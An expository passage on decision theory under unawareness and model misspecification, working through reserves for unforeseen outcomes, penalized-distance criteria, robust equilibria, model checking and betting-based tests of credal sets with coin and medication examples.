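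An observer can also tell whether a person is allowing for surprises. For example, a patient might bet that a new medication is more likely to succeed than the old one but still take the old one, which would make no sense if the patient thought success and failure were the only possible results.

When an agent discovers a new consequence, the theory keeps the odds between the states the agent could already describe, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but the reserve can rise or fall. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left less to explore, whereas the discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA revealed how much more there was to learn. Under the two-parameter rule, a surprise raises the reserve exactly when α is larger than the reserve was before. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, seeing the coin land on its edge on the last of the 20 tosses raises the reserve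 from 0.10 to 0.119. With α = 0, the reserve falls from 0.05 to 0.048.

The theory lets an agent act consistently on its attitude to the unknown, which Karni and Vierø describe in terms of fear and excitement, but it doesn't determine how frightened the patient should be. It also gives every unnamed consequence the same value, u(x), so a mild rash and a fatal illness count equally if nobody has thought of either.

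### When surprises outrank everything else

Simon Grant and John Quiggin's model, as Karni and Vierø describe it, has two unforeseen consequences, one better than every ordinary consequence and one worse than all of them. The agent first classifies each action as open to favourable surprises, unfavourable surprises or none. Any action open to favourable surprises ranks above any action without surprises, which ranks above any action open to unfavourable ones. The agent compares actions in more detail only within a class.

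If the new medication is open to unfavourable surprises, this agent takes the old one, even if the new one would otherwise succeed 99% of the time. The model doesn't assign the surprise a probability, so its likelihood can't change the decision and nobody has to justify a figure such as 0.05. But almost every action could have some unforeseen bad result, so the decision depends mostly on which surprises the agent chooses to classify.

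Walker and Dietz (2011), in *A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness*, take a less extreme approach. Their agent considers different ways of assigning payoffs to its actions in the situations it can describe. To adapt this to the medications, suppose the patient thinks x is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10. The new medication is then worth either 0.2 or 1.2, with an average of 0.7. A patient who is averse to ignorance gives extra weight to the lower figure and may therefore prefer the old medication, which is worth 0.6.

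Savage's sure-thing principle implies that if two actions have the same result whenever some event happens, that shared result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Walker and Dietz argue that awareness of one's own ignorance can lead an agent to violate this principle. Karni and Vierø's agent maximizes expected utility and never violates the principle. Walker and Dietz can describe more cautious behaviour, but their agent still needs a list of possible payoffs, and the true payoff of a surprise may not be on that list.

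### Does unawareness call for imprecise probabilities?

Anthony DiGiovanni argues that no single value for the unnamed consequence is justified when an agent cares about everyone affected by its actions, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni's argument, restated in *Cluelessness* (2026), has three steps:

1. To prefer one action because of its overall consequences, an agent needs reason to expect those consequences to be better.
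2. If the agent understands the possible consequences only coarsely, it may have no reason to expect either action to do better, or to expect them to do equally well.
3. Agents understand the distant consequences of every action that coarsely. Some consequences they have never thought of, and others they can describe only in broad terms, such as "humans settle other planets".

DiGiovanni therefore represents the agent's beliefs by a set of distributions that covers every reasonable way of filling in the details. The agent compares actions by maximality, which ranks action A above action B only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the new medication's expected value ranges from 0.2 to 1.2 across the set and the old one's is 0.6, maximality ranks neither above the other. DiGiovanni thinks the distant future makes every pair of actions incomparable in this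 way, so concern for overall consequences gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

Critics object that maximality uses only the extremes of a credal set. If a policy would do as much good when it helps as harm when it doesn't, and the probability that it helps is between 0.45 and 0.65, most of the interval favours the policy. But maximality treats this interval exactly like one from 0.01 to 0.99, or a set that contains only 0.45 and 0.65. An agent may have chosen an interval to express more than a single number could, yet most of that information doesn't affect the decision.

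The objection is right about what maximality ignores, but maximin also depends only on the extreme members. To give the middle of the interval more weight, the agent would have to spread probability over the members. That would turn the set back into a single distribution, and DiGiovanni considers any such distribution arbitrary.

*A simple impossibility result about rational decisionmaking under unawareness* raises a broader problem. It considers agents that choose by assigning a probability to each action, and proposes three principles. First, the choice should depend only on what each action would lead to under each member of the set. Second, swapping the consequences of two actions should swap their probabilities. Third, an agent that can decide in advance who will make a choice should prefer to make it itself in its usual way, unless another way has the same consequences.

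Suppose that action A brings about some event under member 1 of the set but not under member 2, and that action B does the reverse. By symmetry, the agent must choose each with probability 1/2, so the event has probability 0.5 under both members. The agent now compares leaving the choice to two different substitutes:

| Situation | Who chooses | Event under member 1 | Event under member 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
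| Ordinary choice | The agent itself | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary choice | A substitute who picks A 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Choice only if a fair coin lands heads | The agent itself | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Choice only if a fair coin lands heads | A substitute who always picks B | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last two rows, if the coin lands tails, the event happens under member 1 and not under member 2, regardless of who would have chosen. Under the third principle, the agent should choose itself in both situations, which means preferring 0.50 and 0.50 in the ordinary choice, and 0.75 and 0.25 in the other. But the options have the same consequences in both situations, so under the first principle the agent must make the same choice each time.

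Maximality violates the third principle because it permits the agent to hand over the decision in either situation. An infra-Bayesian agent that wants the event to happen would violate the first principle instead. It would plan before the coin toss to choose B and keep to that plan after heads, because it still considers what would have happened after tails. The result is a problem for rules that consider only the remaining consequences, but it doesn't rule out every use of credal sets.

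*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends another response, which is to prefer actions supported by simple arguments. "It works more often in trials" is a simple argument for the new medication. But the argument's simplicity doesn't limit how bad an unlisted side effect could be, so the patient still needs to consider the stakes.

### Swamping and cancelling

A reserve may seem useless for decisions even if its size is right. If a surprise could be arbitrarily good or bad, it swamps everything the agent knows. If the agent has no idea which action a surprise would favour, it might assume that the effects cancel out and ignore the reserve. Let τ be the chance that the new medication leads to an unlisted side effect, and take this probability from ordinary failure. The advantage of the new medication is then

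0.1 + τ · u(x)

The old medication is better if u(x) is below −0.1/τ, which is −2 when τ is 0.05 and −100 when τ is 0.001. Without a limit on how bad x could be, no positive τ is small enough to make the new medication a safe choice. A range for τ that starts at zero, as Walley's does, doesn't help a cautious agent, because the upper end is still positive.

Cancelling requires both actions to have the same chance of a surprise, with the same average value. This is plausible for two packets of the same pill, but not for an old medication and a new one that fewer people have taken. DiGiovanni objects that discovering one bad side effect is evidence about others, so the two sides are then unlikely to stay exactly balanced. That alone doesn't make the original balance unreasonable, since an agent can think a coin is fair and change its mind after seeing 16 heads in 20 tosses. The stronger objection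 is that having no idea which side a surprise favours is not a reason to think the two sides are equal.

A reserve can still be useful between these extremes if the agent can limit both the stakes and the chance of a surprise. In a bet on a coin, the rules can cancel the bet if the coin lands on its edge. For the medications, suppose no side effect could be worse than −100. A cautious patient would then take the new one if τ were at most 0.001. With s = 2, the upper end of Walley's range falls to that level once 1,998 patients have taken it without an unlisted side effect.

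But this calculation requires the observed patients' outcomes to be representative of the next patient's. Karni and Vierø's patient is worried about long-term side effects, and data from 1,998 people who took the medication for a year provide little evidence about what happens after ten years.

Some critics of DiGiovanni reply that unawareness affects everyday decisions too, since a sandwich might kill you in a way nobody has thought of. But people have eaten an enormous number of sandwiches, and a single meal usually has limited consequences for anyone else. There is no comparable record of projects meant to improve the next thousand years, and no obvious limit on the harm one could do.

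## Penalties for distance: a set without a hard boundary

The catch-all, the contaminated set and the reserve for unlisted outcomes all add something to the agent's model. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues leave the model as it is and change how the agent uses it. Their agent has a set Q of models that it can defend with theory or evidence, but it fears that none of them is correct. When it values a bet, it therefore considers every distribution on Ω and adds a penalty that grows with the distance from Q. A distribution far from Q affects the agent's choice only if it makes the bet look very bad. (The paper came out in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and later work cites the journal's 2026 volume.)

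### The criterion and the coin

The value of a bet f, with payoffs measured in utility, is

V(f) = min { E_p[f] + C(p) : p ∈ Δ(Ω) }

C(p) = min { c(p, q) : q ∈ Q }

Here c(p, q) measures how far p is from the model q and is zero only if they are equal. C(p) is therefore zero for members of Q and positive for every other distribution.

The most convenient choice is c(p, q) = λ · R(p‖q), where λ is a positive number and R is the relative entropy:

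R(p‖q) = Σ p(ω) · ln [p(ω) / q(ω)]

This is the average log likelihood ratio in favour of p over q when the data really come from p. A small λ makes departures from Q cheap, so it expresses more fear. Hansen and Sargent proposed this version, and it has a simple solution:

V(f) = min { −λ · ln E_q[e^(−f/λ)] : q ∈ Q }

The agent can calculate this using only the models in Q, even though it allows for all the others.

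Let Q be the coin agent's credal set, with a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6 on each toss. For a ticket that pays 1 on heads, the least favourable member of Q gives heads a chance of 0.4, so the value is

V = −λ · ln(0.6 + 0.4 · e^(−1/λ))

| λ | Least favourable chance of heads | Penalty | Value of the ticket | Lowest selling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
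| 1 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

With λ = 1, the agent takes seriously a coin that lands heads only 20% of the time. If it had widened its credal set to include that coin, it would value the ticket at 0.20. The penalty adds 0.09, bringing the value to 0.29. The selling price also rises, so this agent refuses the offer of 0.65, which the original coin agent accepted at a loss of 0.15 per toss. Any λ below about 2.3 would have prevented that sale.

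As λ grows, the penalty on distributions outside Q becomes too large for them to matter. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove in a 2021 draft that the value then approaches the lowest expected value over Q, which is ordinary maximin.

### Two preferences and a cautious default

The criterion follows from axioms about two preference relations. The agent's mental preference contains only the rankings that the agent can defend. This preference ranks f at least as high as g if f's penalized value is at least as high as g's whichever single model in Q the agent starts from, and it leaves many pairs unranked. The behavioural preference describes what the agent chooses, so it must rank every pair.

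Two axioms connect the agent's mental preference to its choices. Consistency requires the choices to follow the mental preference wherever it gives a ranking. Caution requires the agent to take a sure amount over an uncertain bet if it can't defend the view that the bet is at least as good.

Suppose λ = 1 and the agent can have either the ticket on heads or a sure 0.35. The ticket is worth 0.48 starting from the 60% coin and 0.29 starting from the 40% coin. The mental preference therefore doesn't rank the two options, and the agent cautiously takes the 0.35. Applying this reasoning to every sure amount lowers the ticket's value to 0.29, its lowest value across Q.

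Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that, without caution, the agent may combine the values in other ways, such as by averaging them. With equal weights on the 40% and 60% coins, the ticket is worth 0.38. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues read each weight as the probability that the model is the best approximation to the truth among the models in Q. The weights can't be probabilities that each model is correct, because the agent suspects that none is.

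### Why plain maximin expresses no fear of misspecification

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call an agent misspecification neutral if it ranks f at least as high as g whenever f's expected value is at least as high as g's under every model in Q. They prove that, among agents who satisfy their axioms, the neutral ones are exactly those who apply maximin to Q.

Given a choice between the ticket and 0.35, an agent that uses maximin takes the ticket, because every model in Q gives the ticket an expected value of at least 0.4. Anyone else who trusts the models does the same. The agent with λ = 1 takes the 0.35, because it allows for the possibility that heads is less likely than any of its models implies.

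This supports the regress objection's claim that an agent with a plain credal set chooses as if it had no doubts about the set. With a finite λ, the agent's doubts affect its choices.

A drawback of this change is that the agent's attitude now depends on the size of the bet. Under maximin, a prize ten times as large makes a ticket worth ten times as much. With λ = 1, a ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.29, but one that pays 10 is worth only 0.51. Even a prize of a million utility units would not raise the value above 0.511, because for a penalty of that size the agent can consider a coin that never lands heads, and a ticket on that coin is worth nothing.

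No other distance avoids this completely. Under the axiom of certainty independence, scaling down a bet and a sure amount by the same factor, and adding the same constant to both, doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent whose preferences satisfy this axiom must use maximin. An agent can therefore fear misspecification, in their sense, only if its caution varies with the stakes. It may be reasonable to be more cautious when more is at risk, but refusing to pay 0.52 for a 40% chance of a million is hard to defend. The agent has to choose λ with the likely stakes in mind.

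### The penalty as an offset

An infra-Bayesian agent can represent this criterion directly. An affine measure adds a fixed offset to the expected payoff under a distribution. If every distribution p gets a scale of 1 and an offset of C(p), its value for a bet f is

E_p[f] + C(p)

The lowest of these values is V(f), so the set of these affine measures is an infradistribution that gives the same values as the criterion. It also satisfies the scaling condition that Aryal and colleagues use, because distributions in Q have no penalty.

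No credal set can reproduce these values. The lowest expected value over a credal set grows in proportion to the prize, so a set that valued the smaller ticket at 0.29 would value the one that pays 10 at 2.9 instead of 0.51. The offsets here record how implausible the agent finds each distribution, whereas Aryal and colleagues' agent uses offsets to record the value of branches that did not happen.

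This representation also provides an updating rule. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues don't need one in their main example, because the investor commits to a plan at the start. Suppose the coin agent has λ = 1, sees 16 heads in 20 tosses and can then buy a ticket on the next toss. If it uses the infra-Bayesian update, it still values the ticket at 0.29. Viewed from before the first toss, a departure from Q after this run matters only if the run occurs, which reduces the expected payoff and the expected penalty by the same factor. Q also still includes the 40% chance, as it did under plain maximin.

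The penalty keeps the agent from selling the ticket for too little, but it doesn't help the agent learn that heads is likely. An agent that averages over models can learn a little more. If it starts with equal weights on the 40% and 60% coins and updates them by Bayes' rule, the value of the ticket rises from 0.38 to 0.475 after the 20 tosses. But the value can never exceed 0.477, the value for an agent that starts from the 60% coin alone.

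### What an infinite penalty excludes

The criterion removes the hard boundary for a fixed number of tosses. Every member of the coin set gives every finite run a positive probability, so every distribution on 20 tosses has a finite penalty. A coin that lands heads 80% of the time has a penalty of about 0.09λ per toss, or 1.8λ for all 20.

The agent also gets a guarantee that maximin doesn't provide. V(f) is a minimum over all distributions, so for the true distribution p, whatever it is,

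E_p[f] ≥ V(f) − C(p)

On average, the bet can therefore fall short of its calculated value by at most the penalty on the truth. Suppose λ = 1 and someone offers 0.75 for a ticket on heads. The agent sells because 0.75 is above its price of 0.71, and it values the sale at about 0.04. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the guarantee limits the average loss to 0.05, almost exactly what the agent loses. The guarantee weakens as the truth gets further from Q, but it doesn't disappear at a boundary. However, the updating rule never leads this agent to stop selling at 0.75.

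In an endless series of tosses, however, every member of the coin set gives probability zero to the frequency of heads settling above 0.6. The 80% coin gives that event probability one. Relative entropy is infinite whenever p gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under q, so the 80% coin's penalty over the whole series is infinite, however small λ is. The agent would still sell a ticket on the event for any price above zero.

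The contrast with an event that is merely unlikely is large. For a ticket that pays 1 if at least 16 of 20 tosses land heads, these are the lowest selling prices:

| Event | λ = ∞ | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 16 heads in 20 tosses | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Frequency of heads settles above 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The infinite penalty comes from another axiom, objective Q-coherence. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two bets if every model in Q gives probability one to the event that they pay the same. The agent therefore ignores any event that has probability zero under every model in Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that the rest of their result holds without this axiom, and that the distance may then give a finite penalty to distributions that Q rules out.

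Suppose the outcome space for one toss includes landing on the edge, but every model in Q gives the edge probability zero. Under relative entropy, a ticket that pays 1 unless the coin lands on its edge is worth 1. If the penalty is instead the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities in p and q, the ticket is worth 0.83, because the agent allows for a one-in-three chance of the edge. A distance like this would let the agent doubt that an outcome is impossible even when every model in Q gives it probability zero, provided someone has listed that outcome.

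Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also mention a discounted relative entropy for endless series, which gives less weight to differences that appear only after many tosses. With a discount factor of 0.95, the 80% coin has a finite penalty of about 1.8λ. Their theory uses this distance for bets that depend on finitely many tosses. If we extended it to bets on long-run frequencies, the agent would go from certainty to complete doubt, because a distribution could match a member of Q for the first million tosses and the 80% coin after that, with almost no penalty. The agent would then refuse to sell a ticket on the frequency settling above 0.6 for less than 1.

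### Choosing the distance and λ

The agent no longer has to defend 0.4 and 0.6 as hard limits, but it has to defend a distance and a value of λ. The choice of distance can change a bet's value considerably. With λ = 1, the ticket on heads is worth 0.29 under relative entropy and 0.28 under the Gini index, another distance that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected payoff. If the penalty is the squared difference in the chance of heads, the ticket is worth 0.16. The same λ represents a different amount of fear under each distance, so an agent has to choose the two together.

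The axioms don't determine λ, but those that connect different sets require the agent to use the same distance, and so the same λ, for all of them. If the limits widen to 0.2 and 0.8 while λ stays at 1, the ticket's value falls from 0.29 to 0.14. But an agent with a wider set may have less reason to worry about what it leaves out. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 draft that a fixed distance doesn't allow for this, and that λ might rise as Q grows. Even with an infinite λ, the wider set gives a value of only 0.2. In this example, replacing the hard limits with penalties lowers the ticket's value less than moving the limits outwards does.

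In macroeconomics, Hansen and Sargent choose λ by asking how easily the available data could distinguish the least favourable distribution from the original model. For the coin, suppose somebody sees 20 tosses and has to guess whether they came from the 40% coin or from the least favourable coin in the first table. If the two coins are equally likely, the best guess is wrong about 46% of the time for λ = 10, 16% for λ = 1, 4% for λ = 0.5 and less than 0.1% for λ = 0.1. An analyst who wants to guard only against errors that could easily go undetected in 20 tosses might choose a λ of about 1. With 1,000 tosses, a 20% coin would be easy to tell from a 40% coin, so λ should be higher.

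This connects λ to the amount of evidence, which is better than choosing it arbitrarily. But the analyst still has to decide what error rate counts as easy to miss. If λ is much too small, the agent values nearly every bet at its worst payoff, so its models have little influence on what it does. Hansen and Marinacci warned of the same problem for sets that allow too many kinds of error.

The regress therefore continues, but it is milder because a slightly wrong λ changes prices only slightly, while a slightly wrong limit can exclude the truth completely. But λ doesn't measure how likely the agent thinks it is that Q is wrong. The weight ε in a contaminated set at least gives an upper bound on that probability. Two agents could agree that Q is probably wrong and still choose different values of λ because one is more worried about the consequences.

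There is some evidence that people treat misspecification differently from ambiguity. Formenti cites an experiment by Aydogan, Berger, Bosetti and Liu, *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (2023), as showing that the distinction is empirically relevant. Such evidence supports including attitudes to both in a description of how people choose, but it doesn't settle how much an agent ought to fear misspecification, which is the question Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues want their theory to help answer.

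### Games in which the fear never goes away

Formenti applies the criterion to games that people play repeatedly against opponents from a large population. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's action is best given the player's beliefs, and nothing the player observes contradicts those beliefs. The beliefs can still be wrong about things the player never sees. For ordinary players, every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, because a player with correct beliefs never observes anything that contradicts them.

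Formenti shows that this fails for players who fear misspecification. In a simple example, the first player chooses between a safe action that always pays 1/2 and a risky action that pays 1 if the second player goes left and 0 if the second player goes right. The second player gets 1 for going left against the risky action or right against the safe one, and 0 otherwise. In one Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action half the time. The risky action then has an expected payoff of 1/2, so the first player is indifferent.

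Now suppose that both players see what their opponents do and know the frequencies exactly, but use the criterion with a squared-difference penalty. If p is the chance that the second player goes left, the risky action is worth

min over p of [p + (p − 1/2)²] = 1/4

The safe action is still worth 1/2, so the first player never takes the risky action and the equilibrium no longer holds. Relative entropy with λ = 1 has the same effect, since it makes the risky action worth 0.38.

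Formenti therefore defines a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every action that players use remains best after they allow for penalized departures from the true frequencies. With the squared penalty, this game has a robust equilibrium in which the second player goes left three quarters of the time and the first player still takes the risk half the time. Formenti proves that a robust equilibrium exists whenever the distances are continuous or are multiples of relative entropy.

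Equilibria without any randomness are less fragile when the penalty is relative entropy. If the second player always goes left, every distribution that gives any chance to "right" has an infinite penalty. An infinite penalty also made the coin agent too certain about long-run frequencies, but here it lets the first player rely on the pattern and take the risk. With a squared penalty, λ · (p − 1)², the first player may not take it. If λ is 0.3, the risky action is worth only 0.3, so the first player chooses the safe 1/2 even after seeing the second player go left every time.

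Formenti also considers players who use their observations to rule out distributions. When such a player evaluates an action, any distribution that predicts different feedback than the player's own model does gets an infinite penalty. If players can see their own payoffs, every distribution that remains gives the action the same expected payoff as the model does. The penalized value is then the ordinary expected payoff, and every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming again. Formenti says these players behave as if they no longer feared errors in any one of their models, although they may still be unsure which model is best.

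## Testing the set from outside

A penalty for distance makes an agent more cautious, but the penalty stays the same however badly the agent's models have predicted the data. In another approach, the agent reasons as if its credal set were right, while a separate procedure compares the set with the data and can reject it. Kriegler's rule for contaminated sets includes such a test.

### The statistician and the Bayesian agent

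Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue for such checks by distinguishing the Bayesian agent from the statistician who uses it. The agent, often a piece of software, has a prior over a fixed class of models and learns only by conditioning. The statistician doesn't share its certainty that the class contains the truth. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to the principal-agent problem in economics, where an employer can't be sure that an employee is serving the employer's interests. They don't think adding "none of the above" as a hypothesis can solve the problem, because its likelihood, even if somebody could calculate it, would usually change the posterior a great deal.

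In their solution, the statistician checks the model by fitting it to the data, simulating many new data sets of the same size from the fitted model, and comparing these with the real one. A test statistic T measures some feature of the data, and the p-value is the share of simulations in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

Suppose Laplace's agent, which gives equal prior weight to all fixed biases, sees 20 tosses that strictly alternate between heads and tails. It then estimates the bias as 1/2. If the test statistic T is the number of heads, the p-value is above 1/2 and the test finds no problem. If T is the number of times the coin switches sides, the observed value is 19, the maximum possible, which the fitted model reaches in about one of 730,000 simulations. The statistician can therefore reject the model without assigning a probability to any alternative.

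Mark Schervish objected that a Bayesian who is willing to consider other models should add them to the class and recompute the posterior. Gelman and Shalizi replied that nobody can include every model that might be correct, and that trying would produce "a mess we simply could not work with". They also pointed out that physicists knew Newtonian physics had problems before they had relativity and quantum mechanics to replace it.

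In one example from their own research, they modelled how income affects voting in each American state, at first assuming that the effect was the same everywhere. Graphs showed that this model didn't fit the data. When they let the effect vary, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The graphs had shown them where the model failed, which simply rejecting it would not have done. Still, according to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman acknowledges that this philosophy is underdeveloped.

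### Ortoleva's rule for changing priors

Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, turns rejection into a rule for changing beliefs. The agent has a prior over priors, ρ, which ranks the distributions it might use, and a threshold ε. It starts with the top-ranked distribution, π, and ignores the rest. When it learns that A has happened, it does one of two things:

- If π(A) > ε, it keeps π and updates by Bayes' rule.
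- If π(A) ≤ ε, it returns to ρ, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that the candidate gave to A, and switches to the one that now ranks highest.

Ortoleva gives the example of an investor who uses an economic model in which a financial crisis is very unlikely. After a crisis, the investor may look for a new model instead of updating the old one.

*Hypothesis Testing and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2014) also presents a version of the rule for credal sets. The agent keeps its set only if every member gave the news a probability above ε. Otherwise it chooses a new set, weighting each candidate set by the lowest probability any of its members gave the news.

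Suppose the coin agent gives weight 0.95 to the set "0.4 to 0.6" and 0.05 to "0.7 to 0.9", with ε = 0.05. It then learns that at least 16 of 20 tosses landed heads. The lowest probability of this is 0.0003 in the first set and 0.24 in the second. The first set fails the test because 0.0003 is below ε. The agent multiplies each weight by its set's lowest probability, which makes the new weights proportional to 0.0003 and 0.012. It therefore switches to "0.7 to 0.9" and starts buying tickets on heads at 0.65.

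This test is oddly strict because one bad member is enough to reject the set. Twelve heads in 20 is an ordinary result for a 60% coin, but its probability under a 40% coin is only 0.035. The set therefore fails, although in this case it still ranks highest and the agent chooses it again. To test whether the truth lies outside the set, the agent should check whether every member predicted the data badly.

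Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, raises the further problem that every long sequence of tosses is individually unlikely. No fixed bias in the coin set gives any particular run of 20 tosses a probability above 0.6²⁰, about 1 in 27,000. An agent that learns the whole run would therefore reject its set whatever happened. The results that would lead to rejection must together have a small probability if the model is right.

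An agent that changes its beliefs in a non-Bayesian way can accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain. Weinstein shows that, for an agent with a single prior, this sure loss is at most the probability of a change of model times the largest amount the agent wagers, so the loss is small when a change is unlikely. If the test rejects a correct model 5% of the time and the agent never risks more than 100, nobody can make it lose more than 5 for certain.

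### Betting against the coin set

A gambler can test a whole credal set by betting at the agent's own prices. De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock (2023), in *Randomness and imprecision*, describe this as a game between a Forecaster and a Sceptic. The Forecaster states an interval of chances for each toss, and the Sceptic may accept any bet whose expected gain is at most zero for every chance in the interval. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (2021) describes the same game, in which the Sceptic starts with one unit of money and can't borrow.

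The coin agent sells tickets on heads at 0.6. Before each toss, the gambler spends half of the current stake on these tickets. The stake is then multiplied by 4/3 if the coin lands heads and by 1/2 if it lands tails. If the chance of heads is c, the expected multiplier is

4/3 · c + 1/2 · (1 − c) = 1/2 + 5c/6

This equals 1 when c is 0.6 and is lower for every other c between 0.4 and 0.6. The gambler therefore can't expect to gain under any member of the set.

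The two multipliers are also the likelihood ratios of an 80% coin to a 60% coin, since 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain that such a ratio is the best bet for someone who wants the stake to grow as fast as possible when the alternative is true. If the coin does land heads 80% of the time, the average growth in the logarithm of the stake is

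0.8 · ln(4/3) + 0.2 · ln(1/2) ≈ 0.0915 per toss

At that rate, the stake reaches 20 after ln 20 / 0.0915, or about 33 tosses.

| Tosses | Gambler's stake, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| 12 heads in 20 | 0.12 |
| 16 heads in 20 | 6.2 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 9,400 |
| 20 tosses, strictly alternating | 0.017 |

The threshold of 20 corresponds to a 5% risk of rejecting a set that is right. If the gambler stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, the expected final stake is still at most 1 under every member of the set, so the probability of reaching 20 is at most 1/20. This bound is Ville's inequality, and *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) gives the general rule of rejecting at level α once the stake exceeds 1/α.

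The agent that sold tickets at 0.65 and lost 0.15 per toss would therefore lose about 5 before the test told it to stop.

### Why nature's freedom doesn't spoil the test

The test works even if the chance of heads changes from toss to toss, because the limits apply to each toss given the past. For any chance between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the gambler's expected stake after the toss is at most the current stake. Since this holds for every toss, the expected final stake is at most the starting stake, however many tosses there are. Ramdas and colleagues call the final stake an e-value, which is any non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the set.

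The gambler can also stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. If a researcher recalculates one after each observation, it will eventually fall below 5% even when the model is right. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. An agent that tests its model while watching a coin indefinitely would also be checking repeatedly.

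Another way to test the set is to bet against each member separately and count only the smallest resulting stake. This also limits false rejections to 5%, but it is much slower here because, on every toss, some member gave a 0.6 chance to the side that landed. The smallest stake would take about 290 tosses to reach 20, compared with 33 for the single bet.

But betting against each member separately can work where a single bet fails. Suppose the agent is sure that the coin has a fixed bias but rules out no value for it. A bias of 1 is then possible, so the multiplier for heads can't exceed 1, and a bias of 0 imposes the same limit for tails. No single bet can therefore increase the gambler's stake. A gambler who bets against each bias separately, always giving a 90% chance that the next toss will differ from the last, has a smallest stake of about 71,000 after 20 alternating tosses. Neither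 method can reject the vacuous set of all distributions over toss sequences, because it contains one that makes the observed sequence certain.

### Choosing where to look

The heads bet doesn't detect strict alternation, as the last row of the betting table shows. This pattern is impossible in the long run under every member of the coin set, but the stake falls to 0.017 because half the tosses land tails. A gambler who suspects the pattern can multiply the stake by 4/3 whenever the coin switches sides and by 1/2 whenever it doesn't. This bet is allowed because the chance of a switch is also between 0.4 and 0.6 under every member, and the stake reaches 20 after 12 alternating tosses.

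The gambler can divide the initial stake between several bets and add up the results. With half the stake on each of these two bets, detecting an 80% coin takes about 40 tosses instead of 33. If the heads bet gets only a thousandth of the stake, detection takes about 108 tosses. The gambler can therefore test in many directions with fairly few extra tosses, but somebody has to choose the directions.

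Smaller errors are harder to detect. The heads bet loses money in the long run if the true chance of heads is below about 0.71, so it fails to detect a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A bet designed for that coin would take about 139 tosses to reject the set, and one designed for a 62% coin would take about 3,600. For a one-off event, the gambler has only one chance to bet.

*Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Chau, Schrab et al., 2025) gives a way to test credal sets without choosing a bet. In its example, a scientist has insulin measurements from several hospitals and doesn't know how well each represents the country. The credal set contains every mixture of the hospitals' distributions. To test whether another sample could come from a distribution in this set, the method uses part of the data to find the closest mixture, then uses the rest to compare that mixture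 with the sample. The method assumes independent observations, so it ignores patterns in their order.

No test can detect a missing outcome before it happens. A test of heads and tails gives no warning that the coin could land on its edge. If the coin does land that way, the outcome space is plainly wrong, and no threshold is needed to show it.

### Why a narrower set is not a healthier one

An agent could also use the data to remove members from its set. *The likelihood approach to statistics as a theory of imprecise probability* (Cattaneo, 2009) compares the set under the generalized Bayes' rule to a group of experts who decide unanimously. An expert leaves the group only after giving probability zero to something that happened. All the others stay fully credible, however bad their forecasts were.

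Cattaneo, in *A Continuous Updating Rule for Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes a stricter rule, the α-cut. After evidence E, the agent keeps a member p only if

p(E) ≥ α · U(E)

where U(E) is the highest probability that any member gave to E. It then conditions the remaining members as usual. This rule allows learning from complete ignorance about a fixed bias. With α = 0.5, an agent whose interval for heads starts at 0 to 1 narrows it to 0.68 to 0.89 after 16 heads in 20. The costs are that the rule is not always coherent and that the order in which the data arrive can affect the result.

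The same rule can mislead an agent whose set is wrong. Suppose the agent considers only fixed biases between 0.4 and 0.6, and mixtures of them, but the coin lands heads 80% of the time.

| Evidence | Interval under generalized Bayes' rule | Interval under the α-cut, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 16 heads in 20 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.56 to 0.60 |
| 80 heads in 100 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.592 to 0.600 |
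| 800 heads in 1,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.599 to 0.600 |

The last interval is very narrow, but it is closing in on the wrong number. The cut compares members only with the best member, so it can't show that the best one also predicts badly. For the original coin set, where the chance can change on every toss, the cut doesn't narrow the interval. Some members fitted the past well by luck, and between them they still give every chance from 0.4 to 0.6 for the next toss.

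An absolute threshold can empty the set, and the set is most precise just before that happens. Suppose the agent drops every fixed bias under which 16 or more heads in 20 flips had a probability below 5%. Only the biases from 0.599 to 0.6 survive, and a threshold of 6% would remove those too.

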